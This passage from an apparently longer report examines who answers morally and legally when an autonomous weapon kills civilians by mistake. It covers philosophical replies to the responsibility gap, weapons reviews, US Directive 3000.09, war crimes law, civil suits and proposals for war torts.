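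Compensation would be a considerable improvement on getting nothing, but Oimann objects that it settles only who pays. She draws on John Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", which rests on evidence that people look for someone to punish when something morally terrible happens. When a robot causes the harm, there may be nobody suitable to punish. In her view, a full solution has to make it possible to punish the right person, which compensation can't do.

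The families may not be entitled to see anyone punished. Their anger is understandable, but it doesn't show that any of the commanders deserves punishment. If everyone was careful, compensation, an honest explanation and a serious attempt to prevent further deaths may be all the families can fairly demand. It is more worrying that a rich army might come to treat compensation as a routine expense.

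Other people hope to close the gap by making the machine's workings transparent, so that investigators can trace each step from the order to the explosion. Dan Saxon suggests that recordings from autonomous drones could make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility. But a record can only identify causes. If investigators learned from the log that the munition hit the bus because it misclassified a luggage rack as a rocket launcher, there might still be nobody to blame.

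Oimann adds that a weak causal link doesn't create the gap. Officers routinely give orders that leave subordinates some discretion, which loosens the connection between the order and the result, but responsibility still passes up the chain of command.

### Engineers' duties and Oimann's rejoinder

Marino and Tamburrini (2020) make a related reply, arguing that computer scientists, engineers and organisations can bear responsibility because of professional duties they had beforehand. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer (2017) go further, arguing that we can always hold to account those who risked harm or made some minimal causal contribution to it. In the example, the engineers had a duty to test the munition and report its error rate. If they had found that it erred once in 100 attacks and kept quiet, they would bear much of the blame for the extra deaths.

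Oimann replies that arguments like these miss the point, because the people who worry about a gap use "responsibility" to mean only the backward-looking moral responsibility of individual users for what the weapon did. Designers, sellers and users each have their own kind of responsibility, and one kind can't replace another. A rifle manufacturer is responsible for making a safe rifle, but that doesn't settle whether the soldier who fired it is to blame. Listing engineers' duties likewise doesn't settle whether the user of an autonomous weapon is to blame.

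Oimann admits that autonomous weapons blur the line between designers and users, because developers now make some of the critical decisions about targets that only users once made. One reply is that an engineer who sets the rule for recognising a truck is perhaps partly a user and should answer for the strike as one. Oimann says that those who offer this reply haven't explained how that would work.

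Her rejoinder succeeds against any reply that infers blame from duties alone, since an engineer who did everything his profession required isn't to blame just because he had duties. But under Oimann's narrow definition, there could be a gap that doesn't make the weapon wrong to use. Sparrow says that a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, but he doesn't say it must be a user of the weapon. If the officials who approved the munition can justly be held responsible for the five buses, his condition seems to be met even though no commander is to blame.

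### Blame for taking the risk

Oimann's objection about designers doesn't refute Seumas Miller's reply, because Miller places responsibility on those who deploy the weapon. Miller (2025) argues that if politicians and commanders know or should know that a weapon is unpredictable and deploy it anyway, they are morally responsible for any unjust harm that results. He adds that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, his policy note of April 2025, stated without qualification that there is no moral gap, even if there is a legal one, but by October he had added "arguably" to the claim.

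Miller replies that blame still requires control, but that the control can come earlier. We blame a drunk driver even if he could no longer steer, because he was able to decide how much to drink. Similarly, somebody decided to use a munition that would sometimes hit buses, even though nobody could steer it away from this one.

This is a good reply in the case of the officials, who knew the error rate and could multiply it by 5,000. But Miller himself distinguishes being responsible for something from being blameworthy for it. Suppose the alternative was artillery that would have hit twenty buses. The officials would still be responsible for choosing the munition, but it's hard to see what they did wrong. If they instead chose the munition over a more accurate weapon because it was cheaper, blaming them seems fair.

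Miller thinks such a risk is easier to justify when the weapon doesn't learn during the mission and has a small charge and a short range, when civilians left the area long ago, and when the country is fighting for its survival. But he thinks it would be unconscionable to deploy a nuclear-armed autonomous weapon that might start a nuclear war.

He replies that people are responsible "if and when" their decision leads to a bad outcome. Five commanders would then be responsible for civilian deaths and the others would not, although all of them took the same risk with the same care. Philosophers call this moral luck. We accept some of it in ordinary life, where a careless driver who kills a child is in much more trouble than one who gets home safely. But even the five unlucky commanders were careful. If we blame people only for the risks they chose to take, every commander deserves the same very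 small amount of blame, or none.

Another question is how much someone must foresee to be blamed. After twenty years of warnings, no general can claim not to know that learning machines can behave unpredictably. But knowing that a weapon may go wrong somehow is different from knowing that it confuses luggage racks with rocket launchers. The vaguer the warning, the weaker the case for blaming someone who took every precaution he could think of. Miller argues that ignorance should itself make leaders cautious. If they deploy a weapon when they can't tell whether it will spare civilians, he holds them responsible for the result.

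### Harm that counts as an accident

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that there may be nobody to blame, but deny that this is a problem. Oimann explains their argument with the example of a bridge. Engineers must design it to a required level of reliability (the "tolerance level"), contractors must build it to that standard, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If it collapses in conditions it was meant to withstand, at least one of these people is responsible. But suppose a once-in-a-century storm brings it down, and everyone had agreed that protection against such storms would cost too much. The deaths are tragic, but it's possible that nobody is responsible for them.

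Sebastian Köhler reaches a similar conclusion by comparing intelligent machines to police dogs and racehorses. A handler who neglects a precaution is responsible if his dog bites a passer-by. If he takes due care and the dog bites someone anyway, it is an accident.

If the army had properly agreed on a standard of one error in 1,000 attacks, the five buses would count as accidents. The standard also helps show when to look for fault. If the munition had hit fifteen buses, chance would be a poor explanation, because a weapon that errs once in 1,000 attacks would hit at least that many only about 0.02 percent of the time. Somebody probably made a mistake in the testing, manufacture or use.

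This reply also fits human soldiers, who make terrible mistakes for which nobody answers. Patrick Taylor Smith points out that deaths of this kind are routine in war, so autonomous weapons wouldn't introduce them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a handbook chapter, likewise argues that a responsibility gap need not be a problem, and John Danaher thinks we should even welcome some gaps. These are reasons not to treat the gap as unique to machines, but they don't show that it is harmless. An army that already finds it hard to hold soldiers to account might reasonably want to avoid making that harder.

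The comparison with the bridge fails because the two cases differ in who agrees to the risk. People who drive across a bridge usually belong to the society that set its safety standard, and they benefit from not having to pay for a stronger one. The bus passengers had no say in the munition's error rate and gain nothing from its use. An army could also set the standard wherever it liked. If it accepted one error in ten attacks, it could describe 500 wrong attacks out of 5,000 as accidents. It seems right to blame whoever set such a low standard, but then the tolerance argument works only if somebody has already justified the risk, which is the question Miller raises.

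An accident that nobody could have foreseen the first time can become foreseeable, because an unexplained software flaw can produce the same mistake again and again. Once somebody has reason to investigate, the army can no longer claim that nobody could have known. If a weapon mistakenly hit two buses that both had luggage racks, and the army kept using it as before, a third such mistake was foreseeable.

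### Accepting responsibility in advance

Some of Sparrow's critics, such as Champagne and Tonkens in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (2015), agree with him that someone must be responsible for every action in a military conflict. Champagne and Tonkens propose the "blank check" mentioned earlier, by which a senior person accepts responsibility even for things outside his control.

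Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), whose proposal Oimann classes as the same kind, call such an acceptance a "moral gambit". Someone decides to design or use a weapon knowing that it may do things nobody can predict, hopes that it won't, and accepts that she will deserve the blame if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard set demanding conditions. The person must understand the weapon and the place where she means to use it. She must accept blame as a judgement on her own character, and she must volunteer, because the responsibility can't just come with her job.

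Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with a lethal weapon one person would be gambling with other people's lives. Civilians are immune from attack, so nobody may take that chance with them. Enemy soldiers may have given up their right not to be killed, but Taddeo and Blanchard argue that soldiers did so on the assumption that someone would intend to kill them, and so did not agree to be killed by a machine doing something nobody intended.

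The trucks in the example have crews, so the munition is lethal and no volunteer could make its use acceptable. But Taddeo and Blanchard classify weapons by purpose, so a munition meant only to destroy radars could count as non-lethal, even if it killed the two technicians beside the weather radar in the earlier example. Taddeo and Blanchard would require the army to minimize the risk of such deaths. Still, like the bus passengers, the technicians didn't agree to the gamble, so it is unclear why the weapon's purpose should make so much difference to them.

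One advantage of advance acceptance is that a general who has signed for 5,000 attacks has a strong reason to question the tests closely. If nobody will sign, the army learns something about how far its officers trust the weapon. But soldiers are used to obeying, so it would be hard to tell whether an officer volunteered freely or signed because his superiors expected it. A signature also doesn't make it fair to blame the general for every possible outcome. If he deserves blame for the five buses, it is because he took an unjustified risk, and he would deserve it even if he hadn't signed.

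### Whether a group can be to blame

According to the remaining replies, it's a mistake to look for one guilty person. This idea has simple and more ambitious versions.

Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (2013) relies on the military hierarchy and would have commanders and developers share the blame according to what each contributed to the weapon's behaviour. Oimann worries that this could be unfair to commanders. An officer trains his human subordinates and has some idea of what they are likely to do, but other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves. To blame him fairly, we would have to show that he knew or should have known that a particular bad result was likely, which would be very difficult with complex software.

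Miller's version is about joint action. Suppose a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone crew studies the video, the crew's commander gives the order and the operator fires. On Miller's view, only individuals bear responsibility, and each of these people is responsible for what he did himself and, jointly with the others, for the death. Miller adds that institutions can redesign people's roles to give them moral responsibilities they didn't have before, which could close some gaps in advance.

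Many modern attacks are the joint work of several people. Oimann cites Merel Ekelhof's study of an F-16 pilot attacking a military base with a guided bomb. Other people planned the mission and checked the target before he took off, and he mainly had to fly to the right area, enter the coordinates and release the bomb. Even so, joint responsibility doesn't remove the control requirement. If nobody involved in an attack could have foreseen that it would hit a bus, they can't fairly be blamed jointly either. If each of them could have foreseen it, they were all to blame already. Oimann also says that the number of people involved doesn't create the responsibility gap, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity that they have to divide.

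Some philosophers argue that a group can be to blame in its own right, even when none of its members is. Philip Pettit's "discursive dilemma" shows how this could happen. For example, three officers might agree to launch an attack only if the target is military, the area is clear and the matter is urgent. They vote on each condition separately. The first officer doubts that the target is military, the second that the area is clear, and the third that the matter is urgent. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the attack goes ahead, although all three officers think it shouldn't.

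If a unit's procedures can produce a decision that no member made, it seems reasonable to hold the unit responsible for it. The unit would owe redress and would have to change its procedures, perhaps by voting on the attack as a whole. This could apply to the army that used the munition 5,000 times, because it has a settled way of making decisions, but not to the loose network of investors, designers and soldiers behind a weapon, who never decide anything together.

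Holding a group responsible remains controversial. Critics doubt that a group can have intentions of its own, and object that sanctions fall on members who had no influence. The Nuremberg tribunal insisted that men, not abstract entities, commit crimes against international law. A bereaved family may also feel that an apology from "the army" comes from nobody. But the family is more likely to get compensation and reforms from an army than from a lieutenant.

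In *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Patrick Taylor Smith argues that institutions should separate the various ways of holding people to account and share them out fairly, rather than ask who is "responsible or not". He imagines a drone that clears a room ahead of the soldiers and kills someone in a split second, using sensor data that its commander can't easily interpret. It would be unfair to put the whole burden on her. Instead, the manufacturer might owe compensation, the commander's career might suffer, and other people might face prosecution or public disgrace.

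To decide what is fair, Smith uses John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who might be an executive or a young lieutenant wouldn't accept a system that protected all the executives and punished all the lieutenants. She also wouldn't excuse the lieutenants entirely, because she might then have to answer for what they did.

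In the case of the five buses, this would spread the consequences from the commanders up to the civilian leaders who chose the munition, giving many more people a reason to bring the number down. It is less clear that this answers Sparrow, because a system can fairly penalize someone who has done nothing wrong. Smith proposes a political idea of responsibility to work alongside the ordinary one, and someone who thinks blame has to be deserved may feel that he has changed the subject.

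### Why the disagreement persists

Oimann and Tollon trace much of this dispute to an older one about what makes someone responsible. Before 1962, philosophers commonly assumed that we hold people responsible because they are responsible, and that being responsible depends on facts about them, such as whether they could have acted differently. The philosopher P. F. Strawson then argued instead that our practices of holding one another responsible, including feelings such as resentment, determine what it is to be responsible.

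Of seven authors examined on the responsibility gap, all those who believed in the gap thought that being responsible comes before the practices of holding people responsible. This makes sense, because if blame depends on facts about control, a new machine can remove that control. People can adapt practices to the machine, much as Johnson said they could, so a gap is less of a threat if blame depends on those practices.

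But defenders of the second view have to explain why an army's agreement couldn't make the earlier lieutenant guilty of what a simulation left out. They usually answer that resentment must also be fitting, but it is hard to explain why resenting the lieutenant isn't fitting without mentioning what he could know and control. Likewise, if the commander whose munition hit a bus did everything that anyone could reasonably have asked of him, it is hard to see how resenting him could be fitting, even if his whole army did.

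## The duties existing law imposes and where they stop

Courts and ministries have to decide who answers for a weapon even if philosophers disagree about blame. Existing rules already give duties to the people who design, approve, order and use autonomous weapons. Governments accept this in principle. In 2019, the expert group that meets under the CCW agreed that international humanitarian law applies in full to all weapons, and that people must remain responsible for using them because accountability can't pass to a machine. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) observe in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the group had mainly discussed what people must do beforehand and had paid less attention to how anyone would answer for a breach afterwards.

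### Legal review before a weapon enters service

The earliest duty falls on the state. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any party that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans this type of weapon outright, as one does with blinding lasers, whether soldiers can aim it at a specific military target, and whether it causes needless suffering.

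The question about aiming is the difficult one for an autonomous weapon, because the answer depends on where people use it. A munition that homes in on radar signals may be lawful in a desert and unlawful near an airport. The treaty's phrase "some or all circumstances" allows for this. A reviewer can approve the munition on certain conditions, which the army can pass on to commanders as instructions.

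A review depends on the quality of the tests behind it. In *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch advisory committee on international law, Boutin (2021) suggests that states test and certify a weapon when they buy it. The tests would cover its legality and how well its operators can work with it.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but published counts have usually found that only about twenty or fewer are known to review new weapons systematically. Others may do so in secret, since the Protocol doesn't oblige states to publish their reviews. It also leaves the government that wants a weapon to decide whether the weapon is lawful, and gives nobody else the power to check that decision. Bo and colleagues recommend that states tell one another how they carry out these reviews.

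The United States has not ratified the Protocol, though its own policy requires legal reviews. Under a memo that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 28 September 2026, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the necessary information (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that he issued a corrected version in November, apparently of the same memo, so the deadline may have changed. Ten days may be plenty for a gun that resembles earlier guns, but it's harder to see how a lawyer could assess an unfamiliar machine-learning system in that time unless the engineers had already answered the hard questions.

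Weapons that learn create another problem. Article 36 covers new weapons, but it contains no test for when an update makes an old weapon new. If a swarm changes how it recognises tanks after the review, soldiers will be using a slightly different weapon from the one the lawyers approved.

### Directive 3000.09

American policy does have a rule about updates. It is in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which also supplied the definition of an autonomous weapon at the start of this report. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012, and the directive was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It sets out what officials must do before they approve a weapon. Breaking Defense reported at the time of the revision that it doesn't prohibit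 any particular weapon.

Its main standard is that a weapon's design must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the wording doesn't specify when anyone has to exercise that judgement. A commander who decides at noon that a munition may search for and attack tanks in a certain valley until one o'clock has exercised some judgement over the use of force, even if he never sees a tank. That level of judgement might be appropriate in an empty valley but not in a town.

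AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, whose view fits this standard. He can imagine AI determining which targets to hit, provided that people are confident it will use violence only where they intend. People would then have to judge the weapon, but not each target. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may be heading the same way. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a revision approved in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them.

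A flexible standard makes sense because a ship's gun and a swarm need different kinds of supervision, but it sets no minimum that a critic can point to. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports a defence official's claim that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop. This is the mistake Horowitz complained about, since much of the directive covers how to approve weapons that can attack without an operator's approval.

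Three very senior officials must give that approval before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon reaches the troops, it must pass a second review, in which the official in charge of acquisition takes the place of the research official. A weapon that already passed must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. This rule covers updates that engineers plan and submit. If a weapon learns in the field, someone first has to notice that it has changed, so the directive also requires the armed forces to monitor weapons for changes that call for new tests.

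The semi-autonomous weapons and defensive guns described earlier don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from incoming objects, or weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. Officials should record why a weapon is exempt. The directive does not apply at all to mines, cyber weapons or systems that aren't weapons, so it may not cover software that finds targets and passes them to a separate weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a single weapon system, which would require a new definition.

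The directive binds people who work for the department. In Hohfeld's terms, civilians whom an approved weapon might kill have no claim under it. Other American guidance is even weaker. In 2021 the Pentagon sent out a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, asked ten officials about ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anybody would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

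Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The director of the review also pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and aren't a formal instruction. That may be the more useful finding, because American rules on military AI can appear to impose more binding duties than they do.

The January 2023 text is the latest version of the directive that outsiders can check, but it may no longer be the one in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered a rewrite within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and journalists don't appear to have reported a new version by the end of November. The department could have issued one without announcing it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise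 autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through review.

### The duties in attack

Once a weapon is in service, three rules of humanitarian law govern its use. Distinction requires soldiers to direct attacks only at enemy fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the commander expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

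These rules are easiest to apply when the target is known, but a captain who launches a loitering munition has to apply them before he knows what it will find. Suppose he sends it to search ten square kilometres for rocket launchers. Destroying a launcher in an empty field and destroying one beside a block of flats bring roughly the same military advantage, but the second strike might kill thirty people. If the munition can't distinguish between the two, the captain has to judge whether the worst strike it might plausibly make would be proportionate. He can draw the search boundary to exclude the flats, but in a crowded city there may be no boundary that makes the launch lawful.

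That seems a sensible way to apply the old rules, but governments haven't agreed on it. Bo and colleagues report that states and experts have debated at length who must do what, when and where, without reaching a definitive answer. One government might read the law as requiring a person to assess every strike, while another might read it as allowing a person to assess the whole mission beforehand. Both can say that existing law is enough, even though their readings permit quite different weapons.

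How much the duty to call off an attack requires of a captain depends on his equipment. If the munition has no radio link, he will learn nothing more after launch, so he doesn't break this rule by failing to stop it. Artillery shells can't be recalled either, but they don't spend half an hour searching for a target. If the captain also has a munition with a working link, the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons could oblige him to use it, but he has no such choice if his army never bought any.

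Boutin argues that the state may then have failed in an earlier duty. States must respect and ensure respect for humanitarian law, and she takes this to mean that they must not develop or adopt technology that cannot comply. She adds that a state can breach such duties before anyone uses the weapon.

### A bus with a luggage rack

Suppose everybody has done these things properly, and the munition has passed its legal review and every other approval. The captain launches it over farmland where scouts have seen rocket launchers and no civilians. A bus takes a wrong turn into the area. The munition classifies the bus's luggage rack as a rocket launcher, a mistake that never appeared in testing, and kills nine passengers. Nobody had any particular reason to expect this.

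The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, used the term "unintended engagement" for a use of force that harms people or damages objects the operators didn't intend to target, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Possible causes included decoys, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The current directive requires the armed forces to minimize the probability of such failures, so its drafters evidently expected some to occur anyway.

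Four bodies of law might apply to the nine deaths.

| Regime | Who answers | For what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state that launched the munition | A breach of its international obligations | Chiefly the injured state |
| War crimes | An individual | A serious breach, committed with the required state of mind | A national or international criminal court |
| Command responsibility | A military or civilian superior | Failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates | A national or international criminal court |
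| Civil claims | A state or a company | Harm to the person who sues | The victims or their families, through a civil court |

### State responsibility

Under articles that the United Nations' International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for an act if the act counts as the state's own (attribution) and breaches one of its obligations.

The captain's launch of the munition would ordinarily be attributed to the state, because an army is a state organ. But Boutin points out that states can act only through people, so if an operator had too little control over what a weapon did, it may be unclear whether the result is the state's conduct. She thinks the ordinary rule about state organs arguably covers weapons that people supervise. It seems reasonable to extend it to weapons that nobody supervises, since soldiers rolling a boulder down a hill is still their state's conduct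 even if nobody steers the boulder. The work of engineers at a private company usually isn't the state's conduct, although the state may be in breach for failing to check it.

The general rules don't separately require intent or carelessness, and Boutin notes that they don't require damage either. But a particular obligation may depend on care. For example, a state that agrees to take all feasible precautions breaks the agreement only if it omits a feasible one. If it agrees instead to keep its aircraft out of a neighbour's airspace, it breaks the agreement as soon as one crosses the border, even if the pilot made an innocent mistake.

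Lawyers disagree about whether a breach of the rule of distinction depends on what the attacker believed. On one reading, the rule forbids making civilians the object of an attack. The captain's object was a rocket launcher, so if the mistake was reasonable, the state did not breach the rule. On the other reading, the state breached it by attacking a civilian bus, whatever anyone believed. Bo and colleagues list the difficulty of establishing whether an unintended harmful incident is a breach at all among the main problems with autonomous weapons. The absence of a general fault requirement therefore helps the bus passengers' families less than it first appears to.

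If the state is in breach, it must make full reparation, which may include compensation and an apology. It normally owes this to another state, so the passengers' government would have to bring the claim. The International Court of Justice could hear the case only if both governments had accepted its jurisdiction. If the passengers' government is an ally of the attacker or has other priorities, the families' case may never be heard.

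### War crimes and the dispute over recklessness

Criminal law covers a smaller set of cases. Every war crime is a serious violation of humanitarian law, but many violations are not crimes.

The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause them clearly excessive harm. Unless the statute provides otherwise, the accused must have meant to cause the result or have been aware that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". A captain who meant to destroy rocket launchers and had no idea that a bus was coming is therefore not guilty of these crimes.

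Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. A person is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without justification. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and the trial judges held that recklessness was enough for this crime. Boutin reports the argument that this approach could be used to convict operators who "envisage and accept the risk" that a weapon will attack civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute is worded more narrowly, and many lawyers think it excludes recklessness.

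Suppose the tests had shown that the munition misidentified one bus in five as a launcher, and the captain sent it over a busy road anyway. He expected it to hit launchers and knew only that it might hit a bus, not that it would. A court could convict him if recklessness is enough, but may well acquit him if the law requires knowledge that the result will occur. The captain in the original example goes free under either standard because he didn't know of the risk.

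A prosecutor might try to charge the officials who approved the weapon, but a court would probably not treat a known error rate as a decision to attack the civilians who are hit. As in the earlier example of the five buses, officials who approve enough attacks can be almost certain that some will hit civilians. This seems close to awareness of what will occur in the ordinary course of events. But the crime consists of directing an attack against civilians, and armies have always known that some of their shells will miss their targets.

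Bo and colleagues point out that international law doesn't make it a crime to neglect precautions in attack and has no agreed definition of the war crime of indiscriminate attacks. So even if the captain had skipped his checks, he might have breached humanitarian law without committing a war crime.

Developers are even harder to prosecute. Boutin thinks a programmer who deliberately makes a weapon break the law could certainly be liable. But a bad strike usually results from a combination of design choices, human errors and battlefield circumstances. She thinks convicting a programmer for such a strike would probably be scapegoating, and considers domestic civil liability more suitable.

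### Why a munition is not a subordinate

Military law also punishes superiors for what they fail to do. According to Boutin, a commander is liable if he had effective control over subordinates, knew of their acts and did not prevent or punish the crime. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, military commanders can also be liable if they did not know but should have.

Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime. It looks promising for autonomous weapons because the commander need not have wanted the crime, but the captain committed none, so his colonel had nothing to prevent or punish. Treating the munition as the subordinate and the captain as its superior doesn't help, because a war crime requires a state of mind as well as an act, and the munition has no intention to kill civilians. The duty to punish also makes no sense for a munition, which the captain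 can ground or return to the factory but can't court-martial.

Boutin describes proposals to extend the doctrine. One would punish superiors when unlawful attacks result from their failure to limit where and how their troops may use such weapons. Another would hold a commander responsible for everything a weapon does if he activated it knowing it was unpredictable, because doing so could be reckless. These proposals might be fair, but they punish the commander for his own decision, so they don't need to treat the weapon as a soldier. They also raise the dispute over recklessness again.

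The doctrine still applies when people commit the crimes. If a colonel learned that his captains were using the munition to attack villages on purpose, and did nothing, he could be liable for their crimes, just as he could if they had used rifles.

### Suing the state or the manufacturer

The families might prefer to bring their own lawsuit. If they sue the attacking state in their own country, they will probably face state immunity, the rule that one state's courts don't judge another state's official acts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had broken this rule by letting victims of German forces in the Second World War sue Germany. The judges accepted that the forces had seriously violated the law of war but held that Germany was still immune.

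The families could sue in the attacker's courts instead. If the army was American, they would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims against the government for its employees' negligence. The act excludes claims that arise from wartime combat and claims that arise in a foreign country. The bus case would probably fall under both exclusions.

Strict liability may make a company pay for a defective product, but American military contractors, including munitions makers, have a special defence. The Supreme Court set it out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a marine who drowned because he couldn't open a helicopter's escape hatch. A contractor isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that the contractor knew about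 but the government didn't.

This defence is easier to apply to a hatch than to a machine-learning system. The army may have specified how often the munition should recognise a rocket launcher, but nobody specified that it should react to luggage racks. A lawyer for the families could argue that the government never approved the feature that killed their relatives. The company would answer that the government approved the error rate, knowing that some errors would follow.

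The court might never reach that question. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American warship had shot down an Iranian airliner, and relatives of the dead sued the government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims because they arose from combat. A government can still choose to pay the families something, but it makes such a payment voluntarily rather than under a legal duty.

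### A gap or an ordinary accident

Nine civilians are dead, but no individual is likely to be liable, and the state is liable under only one of two readings of the law. People disagree about whether this is a defect in the law.

*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, concluded that criminal law could reach people who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit crimes, but that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would otherwise mostly escape liability. It also found that civil claims would run into obstacles such as immunity. The two organisations' later report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), makes a similar argument based on victims' right to a remedy. Both organisations want a new treaty.

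Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, had already replied to critics of this kind in 2013. He argued that even if nobody controls a particular engagement, a human still decided how to program the weapon and when to use it. Charles Dunlap, a retired major general and military lawyer, answered *Mind the Gap* in a 2016 article, arguing that existing law is adequate. American military law partly supports him, because it punishes carelessness that international criminal law does not. A captain who skipped his checks could face a court martial for dereliction of duty, which a soldier can commit through neglect.

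The two sides seem to disagree about what the law is for. Human Rights Watch finds a gap when a weapon kills unlawfully and no person is liable. Someone who agrees with Dunlap would look for a person who did wrong and went unpunished, and the bus case has no such person. A human pilot who looked carefully and still mistook the luggage rack for a rocket launcher probably wouldn't have committed a crime either.

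That comparison is a good reply to the claim that machines create an entirely new problem, but it overlooks a difference. Investigators could ask what the pilot saw, how long he looked and whether a competent pilot would have fired, and these questions sometimes reveal fault. No person made the final decision that led to the munition's error, so investigators can question only people who made earlier decisions, all of which were reasonable at the time. If machines make more of the final decisions, more deaths may be classed as accidents without any change in the law.

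The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the human operator and the chain of command. This identifies who has the duty but doesn't help much with liability. Boutin thinks operators would be very difficult to convict because they may have so little control over what the weapon does.

Bo and colleagues take a position between these two. They find that state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility both offer ways to establish who is responsible, but that the standards for doing so are unsettled. When several people each carry out part of what humanitarian law requires, it can be hard to tell which of them breached it. They also note that opaque software may hamper investigators, while digital logs may help them. They mainly recommend that states clarify the standards of intent, knowledge and care that apply to each person involved.

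This seems the most accurate of the three views. The third step of the argument is correct that reviewers, commanders and states already have duties. But a government that relies on those duties for autonomous weapons is relying partly on standards that governments have not yet agreed on.

### War torts

In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes a remedy for cases like the bus. A state would have to pay when its autonomous weapon seriously violated humanitarian law, and nobody would need to prove that a person was at fault. She compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which caused so many accidental injuries that courts had to develop modern tort law, the law of compensation for harm.

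Under this version, if a reasonable mistake doesn't breach the rule of distinction, the strike on the bus may not be a violation, and the state could still refuse to pay. *War Torts* (2022), Crootof's later article, avoids this problem. It proposes that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts of war as well as unlawful ones, whatever weapon they used. The families would need to show whose munition hit the bus, but not what the captain knew or how the software worked.

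Space law offers a precedent for holding states liable without proof of fault. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a satellite is liable for any damage it does on the ground. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid three million Canadian dollars. But satellites rarely cause such damage, and governments knew this when they accepted liability. Under a similar rule for autonomous weapons, an army at war would expect many more claims. States would also have to let a court or other body hear them, which means giving up some of their immunity.

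War torts would address the gaps that matter most to the families, which are the uncertainty about breach and the lack of a court. They would not satisfy people who want someone found guilty. *Mind the Gap* considered no-fault compensation and found it inadequate for that reason.

Whether required payments for deaths would also improve control depends on the amount per death. If the five buses hit in the earlier 5,000 attacks each carried nine people and all of them died, the army would have to pay for 45 deaths. At a hypothetical $100,000 per death, it would owe $4.5 million, or $900 per attack. Software that cut the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would reduce this to $90 per attack, so an army that cared only about money would spend up to $810 more on each munition to have it. At $1 million per death, it would spend up to $8,100 more.

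The payments could give armies a reason to buy more accurate weapons and keep them away from civilians, but not necessarily a reason to keep a person in charge of each strike. If the software made fewer mistakes than the operators, the cheapest course might be to remove the operators. A government that thought it was about to lose a war would probably launch the weapons and pay later. The money would also normally come from the treasury, and the captain might never hear about it. If the state charged it to his command instead, his superiors would have a reason to ask harder questions before the next launch, but they still couldn't stop a munition that had no radio link once it was in the air.

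## Why a responsible person may not be in control

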